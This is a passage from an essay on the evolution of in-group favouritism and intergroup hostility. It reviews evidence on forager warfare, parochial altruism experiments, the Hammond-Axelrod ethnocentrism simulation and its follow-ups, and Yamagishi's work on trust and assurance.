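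Broader surveys, however, suggest that war is common among foragers. One from 1978 found that 90 percent of foraging societies went to war more often than "rarely or never". Some foragers do live without war, but many of them live among stronger neighbours. The Semai of Malaysia, who are famous for being peaceful, teach their children to fear strangers. One Semai man told an anthropologist that his people would drive the Malays off their land if they had weapons. Peace under these conditions is weak evidence of how people behaved when all their neighbours were foragers too.

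Skeletons cannot settle when war began. The oldest widely accepted traces of war are between 10,000 and 14,000 years old, which shallow rooters take as a sign that it began around then. Glowacki replies that Africa has yielded only about a dozen informative sites from the 200,000 years before that, and most of those contain teeth and fragments of bone. The same remains hold almost no evidence of deaths from elephants or childbirth, though nobody doubts that such deaths occurred. The evidence of early war is also often disputed. At Nataruk in Kenya, researchers described a massacre of foragers about 10,000 years ago, but *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence*, a study of a South African burial, notes that others attribute some of the injuries to damage after death.

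There is good evidence that most recent foragers fought at least occasionally. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, a comparison of many cultures, also finds that mobile foragers had wars, but that these varied in scale, frequency and severity. Choi and Bowles's model, however, requires wars deadly enough for one group to replace another repeatedly. Surveys of whether a society ever went to war do not measure how many people died, and the ancient death rate is still largely a guess.

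### Peace between neighbours

Foragers also had good reasons to get on with their neighbours. In *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, Grueter (2026) sets out Anne Pisor and Martin Surbeck's argument that tolerance between groups arose from the need for resources that people could not find at home. If the rain fails in one valley but falls in the next, a family with friends there can eat. The !Kung of the Kalahari kept up such friendships by exchanging gifts, often with long delays. In Tierra del Fuego, people who found a stranded whale announced it and let others onto their land to share the meat.

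These ties are old. People were carrying stone for tools over long distances by about 300,000 years ago, and Glowacki describes a trade in eggshell beads that began about 50,000 years ago and stretched more than 3,000 kilometres across southern Africa. But groups often raided the people they traded with, and the truces that Turkana herders in Kenya make to share pasture and water usually do not last. Shortage could also make neighbours more hostile. In a sample of 98 societies that Grueter cites, people with unpredictable food supplies shared more with other households, but not with other communities.

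Intermarriage had mixed effects too. It gave families relatives in other groups, but the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley observed that many societies fought the same groups they intermarried with.

In a companion article, *The evolution of peace* (2024), Glowacki explains why people found peace so hard to keep even when both sides wanted it. In societies without chiefs or armies, most wars are raids. One or two men talk others into joining, wait until the odds are heavily in their favour, and attack a few people fetching water or leaving the village. The raiders run little risk and may gain loot, captives and prestige, but their relatives then face the revenge. Because peace depends on nearly everyone holding back, a handful of young men can start a war that most of their group never wanted.

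Groups have invented ways to restrain their members from fighting other groups. In the Andaman Islands, the side that had committed the last offence hosted its enemies at a ceremony. The visitors acted out their anger, both sides sat down and wept together, and then they exchanged weapons and camped together for several days. Glowacki regards peace as something people invented, like a tool, and points out that the abilities that make peace possible also make larger wars possible. For example, a group that can discipline its members can use that ability to enforce a truce or raise an army.

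In *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, Imada and Mifune dispute that raiding is the natural starting point. They argue that Glowacki's analysis leaves out the option of doing nothing to the other group. People who have no quarrel with the next valley need not choose between attacking it and making a treaty with it, and most people, most of the time, can leave it alone.

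### What follows if hostility evolved

People have drawn three conclusions from the claim that hostility evolved along with loyalty: that hostility is good, that nobody can change it, and that it serves a purpose that something else would have to serve if it disappeared.

An evolutionary origin does not make hostility good, nor does it discredit loyalty. In Choi and Bowles's model, evolutionary success and well-being can diverge widely. If each trait stands at 15 percent in the peaceful state and 85 percent in the warlike one, the model's payoffs give the average person about 0.016 per generation from trade and shared benefits in the peaceful state and about 0.009 in the warlike one, where there is almost no trade. The warlike population also loses more of its members to violence, yet selection can keep it warlike for thousands of years.

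Even if this hostility evolved, people may be able to change it. Buchanan and Powell's comparison with water fleas suggested that an evolved response may appear only under certain conditions, and Choi and Bowles themselves wrote that teaching and other experiences can redirect or override human hostility. Glowacki cites a study of 382 skeletons from the Nile Valley in which the earlier, sparser populations had more injuries from violence than the later, denser ones. New customs for settling disputes may explain the decline, though bones cannot show which customs people had. Among Pueblo farmers in the American Southwest, violence also fell over several centuries while the population grew.

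If people readily learn to fear outsiders, each generation can learn that fear again, and a society that has become peaceful may need effort to stay that way.

The idea that hostility serves a function holds up best, but a trait that spread because it was useful may no longer be useful, as is probably true of the human taste for sugar. In the model, hostility supplied fighters and sustained the wars that made self-sacrifice benefit the group, so when hostility became rare, altruism declined too. Something similar may happen in real societies. Böhm and colleagues consider it fairly well established that people who have experienced conflict with another group behave more generously towards their own.

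But people can get the benefits of hostility in other ways. Modern states raise money for roads and hospitals through taxes, and they pay or compel soldiers who may feel no hatred for the enemy. Anyone who wants to abolish hostility should therefore say who will defend the group and why its members will still contribute to shared projects. If they have good answers, the evolutionary history of hostility is no reason to keep it.

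### In-group love and out-group hate

The American psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) that attachment to one's own group does not require hostility to others. In her view, much discrimination happens because people save their trust and help for insiders, which disadvantages outsiders without anyone wishing them harm. In an earlier study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, she and Donald Campbell found essentially no correlation between how highly a group thought of itself and how much distance it kept from others.

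Brewer expected attachment to one's own group to turn into hostility when people believed their group was morally superior, felt threatened, or competed with another group for power, and she knew that politicians could encourage all of these. She claimed that hostility needs an additional cause of this kind. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, use the terms "in-group love" and "out-group hate" for the two halves of the hypothesis that Choi and Bowles modelled. The question is whether people who have the first usually have the second.

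Ordinary games cannot show whether loyalty must bring hostility. If the only way to help your group is to hurt another, you might pay to do so out of love for your own group or hatred of the other. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) separated these motives with a game that De Dreu, Greer and colleagues later used in their oxytocin study. Each player can keep her money, put it into a harmless pool that benefits only her own group, or put it into a pool that benefits her group by the same amount and also takes money from the rival group.

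The harmful pool differs from the harmless one only in that it also imposes losses on the other group. Players put almost all their contributions into the harmless pool, and when groups could talk beforehand, they gave more to that pool but not to the harmful one. In a comparison game that offered only the harmful pool, people did contribute to it, so most of them were probably trying to help their own group and accepting the harm to the other.

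This result seems to differ from Tajfel's, in which boys gave up some of their own group's money to keep outsiders behind. One likely reason is that many people are more reluctant to take money from others than to give them less. Tajfel's boys only had to give outsiders less, whereas players in the newer game would have had to take money that people already had.

Even so, the experiment is only partly reassuring, because in real conflicts the harmless pool may not exist. Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, distinguishes a weak form of parochial altruism, in which people help insiders but not outsiders, from a strong form in which they also harm outsiders. A recruit whose country is at war can't always serve it without hurting anyone, and whoever sets his options can make the weak form look just like the strong one.

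Close bonds can also make fighting easier. *Intergroup conflict*, an introduction to a collection of studies of humans and other animals, describes chimpanzees that groom each other and share food before meeting a rival group, which strengthens the ties they need for a joint attack. It also cites experiments in which solidarity within a group helped its members contribute to aggression against another. *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* (De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden, 2015) reports an experiment in which 95 people played the game of Halevy and colleagues. Parochial altruism appeared mainly among those who had first done a mentally tiring task. In-group love may not make a group want to fight, but it can make the group better at fighting once it has a reason.

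### Hostility depends on the outsider

If loyalty and hostility were one trait, people who make larger sacrifices for insiders should also be harsher to outsiders. Researchers had trouble testing this because they usually compared how much a person gave up for an insider with how much they gave up for an outsider. A completely selfish person gives nothing to either and so looks fair. In five studies of 1,121 people, Böhm and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the two traits with separate choices. In one set, participants divided money between themselves and an insider. In the other, they divided it between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves.

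They describe a person's preferences with a simple formula:

*u* = *x* + α*x*<sub>i</sub> + γ*x*<sub>o</sub>

Here *x* is the person's own money, *x*<sub>i</sub> is an insider's and *x*<sub>o</sub> is an outsider's. A positive α means that the person cares about insiders. Someone who favours insiders has a γ smaller than α, but they are hostile in the strict sense only if γ is below zero, meaning that an outsider's loss pleases them. A person can therefore favour their own group and still wish outsiders well.

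Across all five studies, 51 percent of the measurements fell into two types in which people treated insiders and outsiders about equally. Another 43 percent fell into two types that Böhm and colleagues call weakly parochial, meaning people favoured insiders but did not go out of their way to hurt outsiders. The other 6 percent covered every other combination, including all the strongly parochial ones. In the German and American samples, people who gave more to insiders at their own expense were on average less biased against outsiders. Among the Nyangatom, herders in Ethiopia, the two traits were unrelated. Neither result fits the idea that devotion to insiders and hostility to outsiders are a single trait.

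Generosity towards one's own group and bias against outsiders can still combine to do damage. In one study, 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, long-time rivals in German football, could contribute only to a pool that helped their own side by harming the other. Fans who were both generous to insiders and biased against outsiders contributed the most, although measures of these traits, together with age and gender, explained only 12 percent of the variation. In another study, 425 American Democrats and Republicans could contribute to either a harmful pool or a harmless one. Those who were generous and unbiased gave most to the harmless pool, so generosity did not have to lead to harm when there was a peaceful option.

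Choi and Bowles's model suggests that conflict should make people both more generous to insiders and more hostile to outsiders. Böhm and colleagues tested this among 111 Nyangatom, some living near hostile neighbours and some several days' walk away. In the border area 54 percent had been involved in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16 percent in the interior. Those near the border were more generous to other Nyangatom, but no more biased against the enemy group. Almost everyone in both places already favoured their own side over that enemy, so there may have been little room for the bias to grow.

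In the last study, 236 Americans rated how much conflict they saw between men and women, Christians and Muslims, Republicans and Democrats, meat-eaters and vegetarians, and opponents and supporters of abortion rights. The researchers then measured each person's preferences in the pairings where they saw the most and the least conflict. Participants were more biased where they saw more conflict, but their generosity to insiders hardly changed. The Max Planck Society's *How group loyalty and helpfulness determine our conflict behavior* (2025) quotes two of the researchers, who say that someone might be hostile to people of another nationality but friendly to members of another religion.

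This is hard to reconcile with Choi and Bowles's parochial type, who is hostile to all outsiders alike. But the difference was small (*d* = 0.14), and the study cannot show what caused it. Seeing a conflict may make people biased, but people who already dislike a group may also be quicker to see a conflict with it.

### Who seems to need help

Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, studied how people treat neighbours they know. They worked in two rural Colombian communities, one on the coast and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside the Emberá, an Indigenous people. In each community, participants looked at photographs of the adults who lived there and made three kinds of choice: whether to give coins to them, whether to take a coin lying on each photograph, and whether to pay 1,000 pesos to destroy 4,000 pesos of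 someone else's money.

The last game measures hostility most directly, because the player loses money too. Most people did not pay to hurt anyone, and those who did showed no clear preference for hurting the other ethnic group. Favouritism was much more common. In both places, people mostly made friends within their own ethnic group and gave its members more coins.

In the taking game, inland members of both groups took more coins from the other group than from their own. On the coast, Afrocolombians left coins for the Emberá at least as often as for each other. When Ross and Pisor asked people to explain their choices, they heard much the same rule in both places, which was to take from those who could afford it and leave money for those in need.

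The two communities differed in who seemed to be in need. In both, Afrocolombian households had on average about 3.7 times the wealth of Emberá households. Everyone could see this on the coast, where the Emberá lived beside a landfill after being driven from place to place. Inland, a larger and better-off Emberá community lived on its own reserve nearby, and Afrocolombians often assumed that their Emberá neighbours were equally well off. The inland Afrocolombians helped less, and Emberá participants said they took coins from people who had refused to help them.

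If this explanation is right, some apparent ethnic hostility comes from mistaken beliefs about how rich neighbours are, and correcting those beliefs might do more good than asking people to like each other. But Ross and Pisor compared only two places, which also differed in the relative size and power of the two groups. They did not measure how rich each participant thought each neighbour was, so perceived need is their best explanation, based largely on interviews and months spent living there. Need was also not the only thing that mattered, because the Emberá in both communities gave more to other Emberá, and people gave more to wealthier neighbours in some of the exchanges.

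A history of mutual benefit can also reduce hostility centuries later. Ross and Pisor cite research by Saumitra Jha on South Asian towns that had been trading ports in the Middle Ages. Between 1850 and 1950, these towns were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns, although their populations were more mixed. Jha attributed this to institutions that developed when both groups profited from trade.

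### Groups in between

Most of these experiments sort people into insiders and outsiders, but many real groups fall between the two. A sales team may see the finance department as something between its own members and a rival company. In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, Houf and Schwieren (2026) tested how 376 participants from two German universities treated such middle groups.

The researchers put participants into small groups. Members of a group attended the same university, joined the same online session, preferred the same painter, Klee or Kandinsky, and had completed a short task together. Outsiders shared none of these things with them. In each round a participant silently chose one of two or three cups, each standing for a person, then rolled a die at home and placed a coin in a cup according to a rule. Nobody else could see the die or know the chosen cup, so participants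 could cheat without being caught. The researchers could detect cheating only by adding up the coins, since an honest player would put about 10 of 30 coins into each of three cups.

Insiders always received the most coins. When the person in the middle shared both a university and a favourite painter with the participants, the insider received 11.8 coins on average, the middle person 9.7 and the outsider 8.5. When the middle person shared only one of the two, they received about 9 coins and did no better than the outsider. Houf and Schwieren suggest that people need to have a minimum amount in common with someone before they stop treating that person as an outsider.

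The evidence for a threshold is weak, because each version of the experiment had only about 60 people. A middle person who shared the painter and the session, but not the university, received about 9.3 coins, which could easily differ from the 9.7 by chance. The numbers might be much the same if each shared trait simply added to the person's advantage. Familiarity with the task also mattered. Participants who had three cups from the beginning treated the middle person much like the outsider for the first 30 rounds. They gave the middle person close to a fair share only in the second 30, after reading the instructions again.

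Every extra coin for an insider meant one fewer for somebody else, so the outsiders' losses don't show that anyone wished them ill. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had followed the die whenever it favoured their own group. When it sent several coins in a row to the outsider, they decided the outsider had been lucky for long enough and gave the next coin to an insider.

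## What happens to groups that trust everyone

The usual objection to universal cooperation is that well-meaning people can lose by helping outsiders who give nothing back. The commenter who answered Sotala on LessWrong raised it, and Faria and colleagues rely on it when they predict that loyal groups will replace cosmopolitan ones. In the best-known simulation on the subject, groups gain ground without fighting, unlike in Choi and Bowles's model of war, simply by accepting favours that they don't return.

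### Four strategies on a grid

The political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published the simulation in 2006. Its world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, so every cell has four neighbours. Each simulated individual, or agent, has one of four colours, which serve as group markers. It also has two inherited rules, one for neighbours of its own colour and one for neighbours of any other colour. Each rule is either to cooperate or to defect, which makes four strategies:

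| | Cooperates with other colours | Defects against other colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates with its own colour | Open | Closed |
| Defects against its own colour | Traitorous | Selfish |

The grid starts empty, and every round has the same steps:

1. A newcomer with a random colour and random rules appears in an empty cell.
2. Each agent starts the round with a 0.12 chance of having a child. It then plays a single prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour. Cooperating lowers an agent's own chance by 0.01 (the cost *c*) and raises the neighbour's by 0.03 (the benefit *b*).
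3. Agents take turns, in random order, to have a child with the probability they have ended up with, provided that a cell next to them is empty. The child settles there and inherits its parent's colour and rules, with a 0.5 percent chance of a mutation in each.
4. Each agent has a 10 percent chance of dying.

The agents can't remember, learn or move. After 2,000 rounds, about 75 percent of them were closed, 15 percent open, 8 percent selfish and 2 percent traitorous.

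*The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior* (2003), an early draft of the work by Axelrod and Hammond, reports that 79 percent of meetings were between agents of the same colour, because children settle beside their parents. Agents cooperated in about 90 percent of those meetings but in only 16 percent of meetings between colours. Overall, 74 percent of choices were cooperative, even though most agents were closed. Axelrod and Hammond also halved and doubled the cost of helping, the number of colours, the mutation rate and several other settings, and the share of closed agents stayed between 62 and 83 percent. It also stayed above two-thirds when agents mistook a neighbour's colour one time in ten.

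### A dilemma between groups

A single agent on the border between two groups shows why closed agents spread. Suppose it has two neighbours of its own colour and two of another, and that members of each group cooperate among themselves. Its own group then adds 2 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.04 to its starting chance of 0.12. The rest depends on how the two groups treat each other:

| | Other group is open | Other group is closed |
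| --- | --- | --- |
| Own group is open | 0.16 + 2 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.20 | 0.16 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.14 |
| Own group is closed | 0.16 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.22 | 0.16 |

The agent is more likely to have a child if its own group is closed, whether the other group is open (0.22 against 0.20) or closed (0.16 against 0.14). But agents in both groups do better if both groups are open (0.20) than if both are closed (0.16). This is a prisoner's dilemma with groups as the players, except that the groups in the simulation don't make choices. Closed groups spread because their members' children fill more of the empty cells along the border.

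Strictly, an agent with four living neighbours has no room for a child. If one of the two outsiders dies and leaves an empty cell, the four figures become 0.18, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.16, but their ranking does not change.

The open group loses little directly, since its border agents have a chance of 0.14 instead of the 0.16 they would have if closed. Most of the gap between 0.14 and 0.22 comes from the 0.06 that the closed agents gain from the open group's help. That gap ruins the open group because both sides compete for the same cells. Where groups don't compete for anything in fixed supply, an open group may be only slightly worse off for helping outsiders.

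### Open groups alone and in company

Hartshorn, Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2013) reran the simulation with every possible combination of the four strategies. Worlds with only open agents held 1,707 agents on average, compared with 1,615 for closed agents, 966 for traitorous agents and 659 for selfish agents. Universal cooperation supported the largest population, but it was only about 6 percent larger than the closed-agent population. The advantage was probably small because fewer than one in five meetings was between agents of different colours, even when the grid was full.

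When open and closed agents shared a world, the closed ones averaged 1,369 and the open ones 257.

Selfish agents were a much smaller problem. When the model had only open and selfish agents, the open ones won by 1,517 to 143, and closed agents did no better against the selfish (1,414 to 157). A selfish agent's children settle around it and give it nothing, so selfish families stay small. Open families grow because their members help one another. Open agents can therefore cope with selfish ones, but they lose to groups of agents that cooperate well among themselves and give nothing to anyone else.

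The contest also takes time to settle. Hartshorn and colleagues followed 50 worlds round by round. Early on, open agents led in 16, closed agents led in 16, and the other 18 were close. While there is plenty of empty space, agents rarely meet another colour, and open and closed agents treat their own colour alike. After about 300 rounds the grid was full, families of different colours bordered each other everywhere, and closed agents pulled ahead in every world. When Hartshorn and colleagues made the first 20 newcomers all open, open agents gained an early lead but lost it by about the same round.

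### What the markers stand for

Fredrik Jansson (2013) traced the agents' family trees and found that they were mostly helping relatives, although the simulation seems to show them helping strangers who merely share a label, like the boys in Tajfel's experiments. Of neighbours with the same colour, 89 percent descended from the same newcomer, and 95 percent of related neighbours had the same colour. Colour was therefore a sign of kinship, much like a rare surname in a small village. When Jansson added agents that could recognise relatives directly and helped only them, these agents came to make up 76 percent of the population, and agents that favoured their own colour fell to 16 percent.

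Jansson also removed the grid, so that agents met partners at random from the whole population. With four meetings a round, 86 percent of agents ended up selfish, 10 percent closed and 1 percent open. Closed agents also lost their lead on the grid once each agent had about sixteen neighbours. The result that Faria and colleagues apply to nations of millions thus comes from agents who deal with a handful of neighbours, mostly copies of themselves.

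Hammond and Axelrod knew that the result depended on the grid. In the 2003 draft, only 5 percent of choices were cooperative when children settled in random cells, and 22 percent when agents chose partners at random. Bausch (2015) showed in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* that small changes in where children settle greatly altered the chance that closed agents would take over. Bausch also found more cooperation when the simulation had no groups, which counts against the idea that people need favouritism to cooperate.

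How much markers help depends on how much the recipient of a favour gains relative to what the giver loses. Axelrod and Hammond doubled the giver's loss, so that the recipient gained only 1.5 times what the giver lost. Cooperation was then 56 percent with four colours and 14 percent when all agents looked alike. *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It* (Kaznatcheev and Shultz, 2011) compared several ratios of gain to loss. When the gain was twice the loss, removing the colours lowered cooperation by more than 40 percentage points. When the gain was four times the loss, the difference was less than 10. Cooperation never arose unless children stayed near their parents, and colours only helped to preserve it once the grid was full.

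Kaznatcheev and Shultz explained this with a rule. If a favour is worth *k* times what the helper gives up, a family gains from helping as long as at least one in every *k* recipients is a relative. So agents can help anyone when helping takes little from them relative to the benefit, but have to choose whom to help when it takes a lot. Townspeople can likewise give directions to every stranger who asks, but would soon regret lending money to all of them.

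### Adding memory and movement

Hammond and Axelrod's agents ignore how their neighbours have treated them in the past. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) gave agents a memory. Some judged each neighbour by what that neighbour had last done to them, and others by what anyone of that neighbour's colour had last done. Both kinds could always cooperate, always defect, copy the last move (tit-for-tat) or do its opposite. Agents also had a fixed chance in each round of moving to a random empty cell.

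When nobody moved, about 75 percent of agents judged by group, and most of these helped their own colour and defected against the others. When more than 2 percent of agents moved in each round, about 80 percent judged individuals, and about 70 percent of those played tit-for-tat. Movement had broken up the single-colour clusters, so agents met more outsiders and colour became a poorer guide to what a neighbour would do. When more than 10 percent moved, cooperation collapsed and most agents defected.

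These percentages don't apply directly to people. Agents live for ten rounds on average, so 10 percent a round means about one move in a lifetime. Many people move house more often than that and go on cooperating, partly because their records, references and old friendships move with them. Still, some mixing may make people less likely to judge others by their group, while too much may leave them unable to hold anyone to account.

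De and colleagues also compared the 50 American states. In states where more residents were born elsewhere, people were more interested in other cultures (a correlation of 0.61) and less likely to agree that Americans should always buy American products (−0.65). These are correlations between state averages, and people curious about other places may simply be more willing to move. Buying American is a mild form of favouritism and is weak evidence about hostility. De and colleagues warned that mobility might not reduce bias if people move mainly to live among their own group.

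### Cooperating on conditions

A group that played tit-for-tat, the simplest form of conditional cooperation, with its neighbours wouldn't have to choose between being open to everyone and being closed to all outsiders. Beside an open group, it would get 0.20. Beside a closed group, it would lose a little on the first attempt and get 0.16 from then on. The closed group would also get 0.16, and could raise this to 0.20 by cooperating.

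This works only if the same parties are likely to meet again. Let *w* be the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating can expect 1 / (1 − *w*) meetings, each worth *b* − *c* to both. Someone who always defects gains *b* from a tit-for-tat player at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c* / *b*.

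If a favour is worth three times its cost, the chance of meeting again has to be more than one in three.

Conditional cooperators also need enough others like themselves. Suppose people meet at random, and a share *x* of them play tit-for-tat while the rest always defect. Tit-for-tat does better only if

*x* > *c*(1 − *w*) / ((*b* − *c*)*w*).

With *b* = 3*c*, a share of about 6 percent is enough if *w* is 0.9, but half the population is needed if *w* is 0.5. This may partly explain why cooperation collapsed when De and colleagues' agents moved too often. Neighbours separated sooner, and the clusters in which cooperators could find one another broke up.

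Each player has to remember what the others did, which gets harder as groups grow. Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other, and each earns on average only half as much until another accident restores cooperation. Players can avoid this by sometimes forgiving. A cheat saves *c* and then loses *b* if the other player retaliates, so cheating leaves the cheat worse off on average as long as players retaliate in more than *c* / *b* of cases. With *b* = 3*c*, they can forgive nearly two offences in three. Closed agents in the original simulation never had this problem, because they ignored what their neighbours did.

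Reputation lets people learn from others' experience. In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled people who help those known for helping. Someone who refuses to help avoids a loss of *c*, but misses a benefit of *b* if the next possible helper has heard about the refusal. Helping is therefore the better choice if the news reaches the next helper in more than *c* / *b* of cases. However, a person who refuses to help a cheat may also get a bad name unless people know why they refused.

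People can also leave instead of retaliating. A customer who gets a bad meal can eat somewhere else. Leaving is less likely to start a feud, but cheats can leave too, before others learn that they cheat.

Where nobody can leave or exclude cheats, as when two villages share a hillside, people may have to punish them. Punishing is a burden, so many people would rather cooperate and leave it to others. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, simulated such people alongside punishers and cheats on a grid. The punishers could drive out both the cheats and the cooperators who didn't punish, because the strategies separated into clusters. Punishers then mostly faced cheats along their own borders, where punishing gave them an advantage, and didn't have to compete directly with the other cooperators.

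#### Judging whole groups

People have less to remember if they apply these rules to groups instead of individuals, but they then punish innocent people for what others did. Suppose one in ten members of a group cheats, and an outsider judges the whole group by the last member he met. He will turn away about one in ten of the honest members for something they didn't do. If the members he turns away judge his group in the same way, they will retaliate against his neighbours.

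In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), James Fearon and David Laitin used game theory to show that two groups can avoid such spirals if each lets the other punish its own offenders. A group can punish its offenders more easily if its members know one another well, because they can identify the offender and put pressure on him. On this account, strong ties within each group help keep the peace between them, which is a better argument for loyalty than the one from the grid.

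Conditional cooperation doesn't necessarily remove favouritism, either. *Super-additive cooperation*, a 2024 study, found that players who return slightly less generosity than they receive gradually undermine cooperation, even when people meet repeatedly. Cooperation lasted when groups also competed with one another, but the strategies that evolved often involved responding generously to insiders and grudgingly to outsiders. People in an experiment in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way.

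### Expecting help from insiders

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought that people treat even an artificial group as a system of exchange. On his account, they assume that members help one another and that anyone who helps will eventually receive help, though perhaps from someone else. They favour insiders because they expect this help and fear exclusion from it. Tajfel and Turner had traced the same favouritism to self-esteem.

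Each boy in Tajfel's experiments knew that other boys were deciding how much to give him, so he might have favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him. Everett and colleagues report that when Yamagishi's team tested this idea by paying participants a fixed amount, whatever the others decided, favouritism disappeared.

In other experiments, the researchers told participants which group their partner belonged to, but said that the partner didn't know theirs. People who simply like insiders should still favour them, while those who expect to be treated as insiders have no reason to, because the partner can't recognise them as such. In one such prisoner's dilemma, with 73 participants, people cooperated no more with insiders than with outsiders. Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune found the same in a dictator game, according to *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism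 Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, and concluded that people favoured insiders to protect their reputation in the group.

People also count on favouritism from others. *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game* describes an experiment in which participants chose between unknown amounts of money set aside by a member of their own group and by an outsider. They strongly preferred the money from their own group's member, but only if they thought that person knew the participant was in the same group.

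These results probably overstate how much expectations of cooperation explain favouritism. Balliet and colleagues found a stronger bias when both partners knew each other's group, as Yamagishi predicted. But some bias remained even in dictator games, and Romano and colleagues' participants favoured compatriots in private too. In their 2026 study, *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues still call the role of expected cooperation elusive.

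If Yamagishi is even partly right, favouritism can sustain itself. People who expect help only from insiders will help only insiders, which makes the expectation true. He added that favouring insiders is worthwhile only to the degree that groups are closed to outsiders. Someone who starts treating outsiders well while everyone else stays closed is like the border agent with a chance of 0.14. Treating outsiders well becomes worthwhile if many people start doing it at about the same time and others can see that they have.

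### Trust in strangers

Cooperation inside a closed group may involve little trust. A woman might lend her brother her car because the family would never forgive him for keeping it, and lend it to a new colleague because she judges him to be honest. Toshio and Midori Yamagishi called the first kind of confidence assurance and the second trust, in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994). Assurance is safer, but it keeps people with the partners they already have, so they miss out on more as better opportunities appear elsewhere.

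Suppose a merchant earns 10 from each deal with his cousin. A deal with a stranger earns him 16 if the stranger is honest and nothing otherwise, so he does better with strangers if more than 62.5 percent of them are honest. If 70 percent are honest, a deal with a stranger earns him 11.2 on average. But a merchant who believes the figure is 60 percent will deal only with his cousin, and so will never get the evidence that he is wrong. His mistake can last a lifetime, whereas a merchant who trusts strangers too much will quickly lose money and learn from it.

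Several experiments show that uncertainty makes people more likely to stay with familiar partners. In one by Peter Kollock, described by Cheshire and Cook (2004), participants traded goods whose true value was either known to everyone or hidden until the deal was done. When it was hidden, they more often stayed with partners who had been honest with them, and passed up possibly better deals with people they hadn't tried. Yamagishi, Yamagishi and colleagues found the same in a simulated market of buyers and sellers (*Trust and commitment formation*, 1995). Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe found that people in the United States and Japan who generally trusted others committed to one partner less often (*Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, 1998). A Japanese experiment by Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues gave the same result, though a third prediction of the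 theory failed (*Trust and commitment under social uncertainty*, 1996).

This theory led Yamagishi to reject the common view that Japanese business ran on a high level of trust. *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* notes that many people held this view because of Japan's stable and cooperative relationships. Yamagishi's surveys found that Japanese people trusted others in general appreciably less than Americans did, and he concluded that Japanese cooperation relied more on assurance. Later experiments mentioned in *Commitment-enhancing tools in centipede games* fit this conclusion, since Japanese participants trusted a familiar partner more than Western participants did, and cooperated more when they felt in control.

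Members of a close-knit group may cooperate well with each other, but the group may prepare them poorly to cooperate with anyone else. That would weaken the argument that people must learn loyalty to a small group before they can trust a larger one.

People who trust strangers may not be easy to exploit. According to the summary of one of Yamagishi's projects in KAKEN, the Japanese database of publicly funded research, trusting people paid more attention to signs that someone was untrustworthy and were better at predicting how others would play. Perhaps trusting people get more practice because they meet more strangers, or perhaps people who judge character well can trust more safely. Either way, they resembled conditional cooperators, who expect the best of others until the evidence points the other way. They differ in this from the open agents on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, which can't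 adjust to how others behave.

### From simulated agents to human policy

The simulation shows that in-group favouritism can spread without hatred, reasoning or any plan. It also shows that universal cooperation is vulnerable when the cooperators have little space, cannot withdraw help, and live beside groups that help only their own members. Anyone who recommends universal cooperation for people should be able to say which of those conditions doesn't hold.

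But the simulation can't show that human favouritism arose this way, or that people are stuck with it. Axelrod and Hammond left open whether parents pass on strategies through culture, biology or both. The grid also doesn't predict human behaviour very well. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues had 169 volunteers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with fixed neighbours on a grid. Cooperation fell to around 20 percent, so the grid didn't sustain it as it does among simulated relatives. Many volunteers cooperated more when their neighbours had, depending also on what they themselves had done the round before, so they were neither open nor closed.

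People can change their strategies within a lifetime. *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) models a population in which nobody is born or dies. Each agent has a fixed ethnic marker and a changeable one, like a style of dress or a publicly stated opinion. Agents can define their in-group by either marker, both or neither, and they occasionally copy all the changeable traits of someone who is doing better. Most came to define their group by the changeable marker and cooperated across ethnic lines. Occasionally, groups that used both markers spread, and ethnic discrimination rose sharply within a single generation. Because Hales and Edmonds made agents prefer to deal with insiders, their model can't show whether group loyalty would fade. It does suggest that the lines between groups can move quickly, which can reduce ethnic discrimination or increase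 it.

Thinking before acting can also reduce favouritism. In *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm*, Maeda and Hashimoto (2020) found that participants in a prisoner's dilemma favoured insiders when they had to decide intuitively, but not when they were made to deliberate about either the other person's feelings or their own interests. This was one laboratory experiment with artificial groups, and people have had plenty of time to deliberate about their nations and religions without giving up favouritism. Still, because favouritism weakens when people stop to think, it is a poor basis for predicting what parliaments and courts must do.

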